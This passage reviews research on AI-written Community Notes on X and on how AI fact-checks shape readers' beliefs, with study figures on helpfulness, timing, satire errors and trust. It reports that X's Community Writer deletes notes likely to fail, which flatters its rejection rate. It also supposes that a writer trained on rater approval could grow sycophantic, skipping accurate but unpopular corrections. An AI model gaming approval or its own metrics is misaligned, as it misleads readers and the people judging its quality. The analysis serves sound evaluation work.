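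The Community Writer also checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time and helps explain how it produced 52% of the visible notes with 22% of the ratings. Early deletion also means few of its notes last long enough for raters to reject them, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence of quality.

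Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with an 86% rise in the number of notes shown each day between September 2025 and September 2026. According to R Street's figures, people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through the study, which supports the idea that AI notes at first added to human notes rather than replacing them. It is less clear whether this was still true in June, when no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a visible note. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing because a bot had usually written a note first.

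### A field test on 1,597 posts

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A version of the study appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* For each post that users had flagged, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5 mini then assessed whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It classified 29% of the posts as not needing a note and another 6.9% as lacking enough evidence.

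The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts, and 42,521 volunteers gave the two sets 108,169 ratings. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful".

| Raters' politics | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 68% | 18% | 29% |
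| Neutral | 90% | 77% | 8% | 18% |
| Right | 73% | 67% | 24% | 29% |

All three political groups preferred the AI notes to the human ones, with the smallest difference on the right. But X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human ones (18.0%).

Timing explains much of this. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the scoring system pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, Li and Bakker found that X had shown 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. That comparison covers only 405 notes, so it could easily miss a small difference in either direction.

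When the scores were recalculated using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The main analysis gave similar results when restricted to the 814 posts with both kinds of note, so the AI's advantage didn't come from choosing easier posts.

The advantage is smaller than the table suggests. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%. When Li and Bakker compared X's own helpfulness scores, counting every post equally, the AI note scored higher only 46% of the time. People choose which notes to rate, so AI and human notes may have attracted somewhat different raters. Overall, volunteers seem to have found this system's notes about as good as human ones, and perhaps slightly better. That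 is still a strong result for an automated writer, because the share of its notes that were shown was higher than that of 85% of individual human writers.

R Street reports a much larger gap in the AI's favour. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. But the AI and human notes were on different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people also write about cryptocurrency spam and posts that hardly anyone sees. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes did twice as well as R Street's human average. In addition, almost a fifth of the human notes in R Street's data classed the post as not misleading, and X never shows such notes.

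The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. On AI-generated pictures and video, it had no clear advantage over people. R Street suggests that AI is naturally better at detecting altered media, because AI writers tagged 39% of their notes "manipulated media" and people only 13%. Those figures don't measure whether the tags were correct, so Li and Bakker's ratings are better evidence. Their system also missed some posts, since human notes later appeared under 7.8% of those it had classified as not needing one.

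### What "helpful" says about truth

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and there is no list of correct verdicts to check the notes against. Visible notes may well be accurate most of the time. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it covered one well-documented subject, before the AI programme began. Li and Bakker didn't check accuracy, but raters could tick reasons for criticising a note, and they ticked "incorrect" in about 23% of critical ratings of both AI and human notes.

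The Community Writer could widen the gap between what raters find helpful and what is true. X trained one of the tool's two writing models on what raters had found helpful, and the tool chooses between drafts by predicting raters' approval. Training on people's approval is also a likely cause of sycophancy in chatbots. A note writer trained this way might learn to skip accurate corrections that one side dislikes, or to make a weak correction sound convincing. Miller and colleagues measure approval rather than accuracy, so their results can't show whether this happens.

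Requiring agreement across political sides is a good defence against slanted notes, but a weaker one against a wrong date or a misidentified photograph, because raters on both sides may lack the information to notice the mistake. The Tow Center found AI notes that called President Trump a "private citizen" or dated the end of his presidency to January 2021. Raters kept these notes from appearing, but anyone who follows the news could have caught the errors.

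The AI note that wrongly dated the Boston protest footage was a harder case, because raters had neither approved nor rejected it when screenshots began to spread. An account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the note. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*, counted 1,143 published notes from this bot since 1 September, more than from any other contributor. The bot later posted a correction of its mistake, with a screenshot of its own note.

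The Community Writer now has a filter that might have stopped the Boston note, whose links didn't support its date. If a draft claims that a picture or video is old, a model compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, and the draft passes only if the pages contain exactly the same picture or video.

People can also correct an AI's note before it appears. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections, extra context and criticism of sources. Helpfulness rose most when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, which suggests that volunteers catch serious mistakes, but this result is based on only 285 revisions. X showed collaborative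 notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

### Raters who rely on the same model

Only people may rate notes, according to nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note*. The interface for AI writers has no function for rating. But human raters can ask a chatbot whether a note is right. Suppose ten raters each have a 30% chance of spotting an error. If they check independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will spot it. If they all rely on the same model, and it is also 30% likely to spot the error, that chance falls to 30%. It is lower still if the model wrote the note.

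No study here measures how often raters consult AI, but some note writers seem to rely on it. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human-written notes linked to Grok's account on X. Their own system also used Grok to gather evidence, though another company's model wrote the notes. Two notes from separate writers may therefore rely on the same mistaken search, and raters from opposite sides who ask Grok about those notes could agree because of the same mistake. The formula would count that as agreement between people with different viewpoints.

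Organised raters are a more established problem. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours, but lost it about a day after the appeal. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals. This case shows how a campaign could hide a note. Getting a false note shown is harder because it takes support from both sides.

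Fake or automated accounts might be able to sway a note's helpfulness score. The software treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes for it to estimate their viewpoint, and Goyal and colleagues warn that apparently neutral raters affect the score most. They propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings match the notes' estimated quality after adjusting for politics. In tests on heavily rated notes, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current formula's accuracy, and it resisted simulated attacks better. But it might not help if volunteers all copied one chatbot, because they would agree with each other and could gain influence as a result.

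### Jokes and satire

The scoring formula has no term for satire, so a note on a joke has to pass the same threshold as any other note. On posts with both AI and human notes, critical raters ticked "note not needed" for 37% of the AI notes and 26% of the human ones. Li and Bakker say this often happened when their system had taken a joke, satire or an opinion too literally. They had told it to check the author's profile for signs of parody and the comments for signs that people were laughing.

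R Street found the same complaint about all the AI writers, that their notes could be accurate without addressing the post's point. One note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke about popular culture. Another correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

Yet R Street also reports that X showed 25.9% of AI notes about satire and jokes, compared with 6.6% of human ones. The two findings are compatible because R Street sorted notes by keywords in their text. A note that warns "this is satire" contains such a keyword, but a note that corrects a joke as if it were a serious claim probably doesn't. The 25.9% figure is therefore based mostly on notes in which the AI recognised the joke, so it is weak evidence of how often the AI missed one.

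Developers can reduce these errors. R Street reports that nathanpmyoung's first bot produced too many poor notes and improved after he gave it a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. The model that chooses posts for the Community Writer takes into account whether a post comes from a known parody account. This should help with established satirists but not with an ordinary user's sarcastic reply.

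## What AI fact-checks do to readers' beliefs

Whether a fact-check helps or harms readers depends on its accuracy and on whether they pay attention to it, understand it and believe it. Researchers measure the effect by randomly choosing which people see a claim with a fact-check and which see the claim alone, then comparing what the two groups believe.

Studies often report discernment, which is the share of true claims people believe minus the share of false claims they believe. If readers believe 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, their discernment is 30 points. A fact-check that made them doubt all headlines equally would lower both shares by the same amount and leave discernment unchanged.

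### An early experiment with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment found no benefit from AI fact-checks. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,159 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it.

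One group of participants saw no fact-check, a second saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and a third could click a button to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web. It was good at rejecting false headlines but confirmed very few true ones.

| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
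| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

People who saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than people who saw no check, but this difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because readers believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it was unlikely to have the same effect.

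This doesn't show that readers prefer human fact-checkers. The researchers didn't tell participants that people had written the human fact-checks, which always opened with the correct verdict and added whether the publisher was trustworthy. They also added this group a year after the others, which gave readers more time to learn which headlines were true. An AI that was equally accurate and clear might have done just as well.

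ChatGPT's fact-checks did the most harm when they were wrong or uncertain. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines that received uncertain answers rose by 9 points. These results depend on very few headlines, and the researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis. The rise in belief may come from ChatGPT's wording. Its uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that" and then stated that it had no information, so a hurried reader might remember only that the claim was possible.

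When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer, those who opened it were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that it had correctly rejected. People may have opened the answer for headlines they already found believable, and many of them then kept their opinion, so the answer probably didn't cause the difference.

DeVerna said in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) that the ChatGPT version in the study was "now outdated". Current chatbots confirm far more true headlines, so the study's overall result is a poor guide to their effect on readers. But readers can still lose trust in an accurate story when a newer model labels it false.

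### Newer models move readers further

In a survey experiment with 1,592 American participants, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate. The effects were about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checking, though the comparison is rough because those studies used different claims and different people.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let people question a chatbot themselves. Across two studies, 705 Americans each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a version of GPT-5.1 with web search about each headline, and then rated their trust again. The bot began every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and had to cite a fact-checking site where possible. It labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and on whether the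 headlines were true.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the bot wrongly rejected a true headline, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true, perhaps because some of the false headlines seemed implausible whatever the bot answered.

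Calling false headlines "unverifiable" lowered readers' trust in them, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers raised belief in them in a separate experiment. One possible reason is that "unverifiable" sounds like criticism, while ChatGPT's "it is possible" sounds like mild support. Neither experiment compared the two wordings directly.

He and colleagues suggest that their results differ from DeVerna's because their bot could search the web, the headlines were recent and people could ask follow-up questions. The bot's higher accuracy alone could explain much of the difference. But everyone rated the same headline just before and just after using the bot, so some people may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it.

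### When a checker does more harm than good

The trust changes from the first study show how a checker's errors can outweigh its benefits. Suppose that a share *s* of posts are false, and that a checker gives the right verdict on a share *a* of the true posts and *b* of the false ones. It never answers "unverifiable". Readers' trust then moves in the right direction by an average of

(1 − s) × [0.93a − 0.96(1 − a)] + s × [0.78b − 0.45(1 − b)]

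A negative result means that readers would have been better off without the checker.

The next two checkers both catch 90% of false posts. The careful one also gets 85% of true posts right, but the suspicious one gets only 30% right, similar to the two weakest models in AlDahoul and Zaki's test of PolitiFact claims. The last row shows the result if readers react half as strongly to wrong verdicts, perhaps because they open the cited page and see that it doesn't support the answer.

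| | Half of posts false | One in twenty false |
|---|---|---|
| Careful checker | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Suspicious checker | +0.13 | −0.34 |
| Suspicious checker, readers resist its errors | +0.31 | −0.02 |

An AI fact-checker that leans toward calling posts false seems slightly useful when half the posts are false, as they are in most experiments. In a feed where nearly all posts are true, it mostly makes people distrust accurate posts. Almost all of that harm disappears if readers aren't swayed by its errors.

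If readers react as they did in the first study, a checker has to be right about at least 51% of true posts to do more good than harm on those posts. If their reaction to its mistakes is only half as strong as in that study, 34% is enough.

Real readers would probably stop trusting a checker that kept rejecting news they knew to be true, so the suspicious checker might do less harm than the table suggests. By contrast, people have little reason to doubt the rare mistakes of a checker that is nearly always right. The formula also gives every post equal weight, although wrongly confirming a fake cure could matter much more than wrongly rejecting celebrity news.

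### Whether politics gets in the way

Knowing which AI wrote a fact-check can affect how people respond. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Knowing that a fact-check came from Perplexity didn't divide them in this way.

He and colleagues tested political slant without a famous name. They made one version of their bot lean left and another right by limiting each to news outlets from that side and instructing it to reflect that side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Most could tell which way each bot leaned.

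The bots' apparent political slant made little difference. In the first study, where everyone used both bots, trust in false headlines fell about equally whichever side the bot seemed to be on. For true headlines, the bot's politics mattered only when the headline was far from the reader's views. Trust in such a headline rose less if the bot also seemed politically distant from the reader than if it seemed fairly moderate.

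People still preferred a bot from their own side. In the second study, where they could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Because few people used a bot they disagreed with, the study is weak evidence about how they would react to one.

Grok may divide people more than these unnamed bots did because people already have opinions about Grok and Musk. Participants in the study by He and colleagues also had to talk to the bot, which may have made them pay more attention to its evidence than to its politics.

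People can also accept an AI's criticism of their own side. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) tested how four ChatGPT labels, from "accurate" to "inaccurate", affected how accurate people thought news headlines were. The labels had a strong effect, and ratings fell sharply when ChatGPT labelled a headline from the reader's own side inaccurate. The effect varied with people's politics, but much less than with the label.

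Asking people whether they trust AI fact-checkers gives less direct evidence of how fact-checks affect beliefs, because someone may distrust AI in general and still change their mind after reading a good answer. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports on 291 Americans who saw headlines with both AI and human fact-checks. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes two experiments in which the political leanings of 370 social media users in the United States and Britain affected how they judged AI and human fact-checkers. The Colorado researchers studied how people judge the source of a rating, not which source works better.

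### Confidence, detail and caveats

An AI can change people's minds without sounding certain. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans used a slider to rate how likely factual claims were to be true and how far they agreed with opinions. They then read an AI's answer and rated the statement again.

The researchers varied the answers' detail and tone. Some answers gave one source and one fact, while others gave several sources, facts and statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or very confident ("Undoubtedly"). Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most overall. Very confident answers also shifted people's ratings on the slider, but they were less likely to make people switch sides.

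In 19% of all responses, people moved away from the AI's position, and they were more likely to do so after hesitant answers. Some had misunderstood the AI, since the figure fell to 12% when the researchers went by what participants thought it had meant. On the example question about where the 2016 Olympics took place, a reader may take the correct answer "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" as a guess.

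The AI was always right about the factual claims, and participants' accuracy on those rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment therefore measured how much caution reduces the benefit of a correct answer, but not how much it helps when the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on incorrect answers. Ideally, a model would hedge only when it is likely to be wrong, but that is hard for models that rate themselves highly confident most of the time, as the five in Lenz's August study did.

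Evidence seems to change people's beliefs more than a persuasive manner does. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that this effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. But in a newer study led by Costello, cited by He and colleagues, models could strengthen belief in conspiracies as effectively as they weakened it.

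None of these experiments compared a polite correction with a rude one, so they can't show whether Grok's occasional insults put people off or make its answers more memorable.

Caveats can also disappear before anyone reads them. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to another, and the cautious wording became more assertive. Readers then found the texts half a point to one point more credible on a seven-point scale, although the evidence hadn't changed. Their intentions to act on the information changed less. The same could happen to a fact-check when one model summarises search results and another turns the summary into a short reply.

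Little evidence shows whether a caveat works less well at the end of an answer. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), 52 people read financial, medical and AI-related information with warnings in different positions. Bold warnings at the end had the highest average influence, but the differences between positions could have been due to chance. Some readers took a general warning about AI as a sign of openness, which might increase their trust. The study didn't test fact-checks, where a late caveat can change the verdict. For example, a reader who stopped after the first word of "True, although the photograph is from 2019" would be misled.

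Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't necessarily stop people from using it. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research in which people who got news from chatbots knew that the answers were imperfect but still preferred them to clicking on individual stories. Because these readers already know about the errors, a note about what the model couldn't check, such as where a photograph came from, would be more useful to them than a standard warning that AI can make mistakes.

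### What happens to people's own judgement

If people learn from an AI's corrections, they should get better at spotting false stories without it. Rani and colleagues tested this at the MIT Media Lab and presented the results at the CHI 2026 conference. They followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks.

In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. They discussed each one with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web, and then judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items that their system got wrong, so the study tested reliance on a chatbot that was usually right.

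Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. Those who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, and those who started with the right one almost always kept it. But participants didn't get better at judging items by themselves.

| Unassisted test | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (not statistically significant) |
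| At the end of the session, after using it | −15.3 points |

The second drop came almost entirely from fake items. People may have become less watchful after letting the chatbot do the work, or they may have been tired by the end of a 40-minute session. No group did the same tests without AI, so the study can't establish that the chatbot caused the decline.

The 15-point drop is the difference between tests taken after using the chatbot in the first session and in the last. MIT News incorrectly reported it as a decline from before the study started. The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. They show no clear loss, but also no sign of learning, even though about a quarter of participants came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes.

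The participants' comments are hard to interpret. One person described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, and the researchers quoted this comment as an example of both growing dependence on AI and growing scepticism. Both may be true, since someone can notice that they are relying on a tool without getting better at the task.

Chatbots might teach people to spot fakes better by asking questions than by giving answers. Rani and colleagues found that people whose conversations included guiding questions, such as what in the picture looked odd, did better on fake items afterwards. They tended to do slightly worse while the chatbot was still helping, though that difference could have been chance. The researchers looked at many conversational strategies and didn't assign them at random, so the idea needs testing before anyone redesigns chatbots around it. People who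 only want to know whether a photograph is real may also not want to be taught how to judge it.

### Public replies in an argument

In most of these experiments, people judged headlines in private and had nothing to defend. Grok's replies are public, and often come after someone has asked it to prove an opponent wrong. Accepting the correction may then mean admitting a mistake in front of others. Someone might accept it privately but keep arguing, which neither a survey nor the visible thread would reveal.

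People in an argument can also choose which answers to share. The Quint describes a dispute on X about education in two Indian states. A woman posted a screenshot of a Grok reply that seemed to support her. Perplexity then supported the claim too, but its answer changed when another user changed the question. A more detailed prompt produced the answer that the comparison might be misleading. Someone following the argument would see several verdicts, each posted by a person with a reason to choose it, whereas survey participants normally see one.

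A more realistic survey can solve part of the problem. In September 2025 Hegemann tested fact-checks on invented social media posts with varied profile names, pictures and numbers of likes. Hegemann randomised whether a fact-check appeared and what kind it was, then measured whether people engaged with the post. The results, reported on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), suggest that AI checks may be the best way to reduce engagement with misleading posts among Republicans. Hegemann had expected AI notes to be less effective than professional labels or Community Notes. The simulated feed still differs from real social media because participants have no reputation to protect and no followers waiting for a reply.

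Researchers also make sure that survey participants see the fact-check, whereas few people see most of Grok's replies on X. An answer that changes many minds in an experiment may therefore do little to stop a viral post.

To measure these effects, X could randomly delay some of Grok's replies and compare what people post and share in the meantime. That would show changes in behaviour, but researchers would still have to ask people what they believed. They would also need to include jokes, because the headline experiments used claims with a clear true or false answer. Those experiments can't show whether someone who posts a sarcastic remark about Harwick's drains would learn anything from a correction or conclude that the AI had missed the point.
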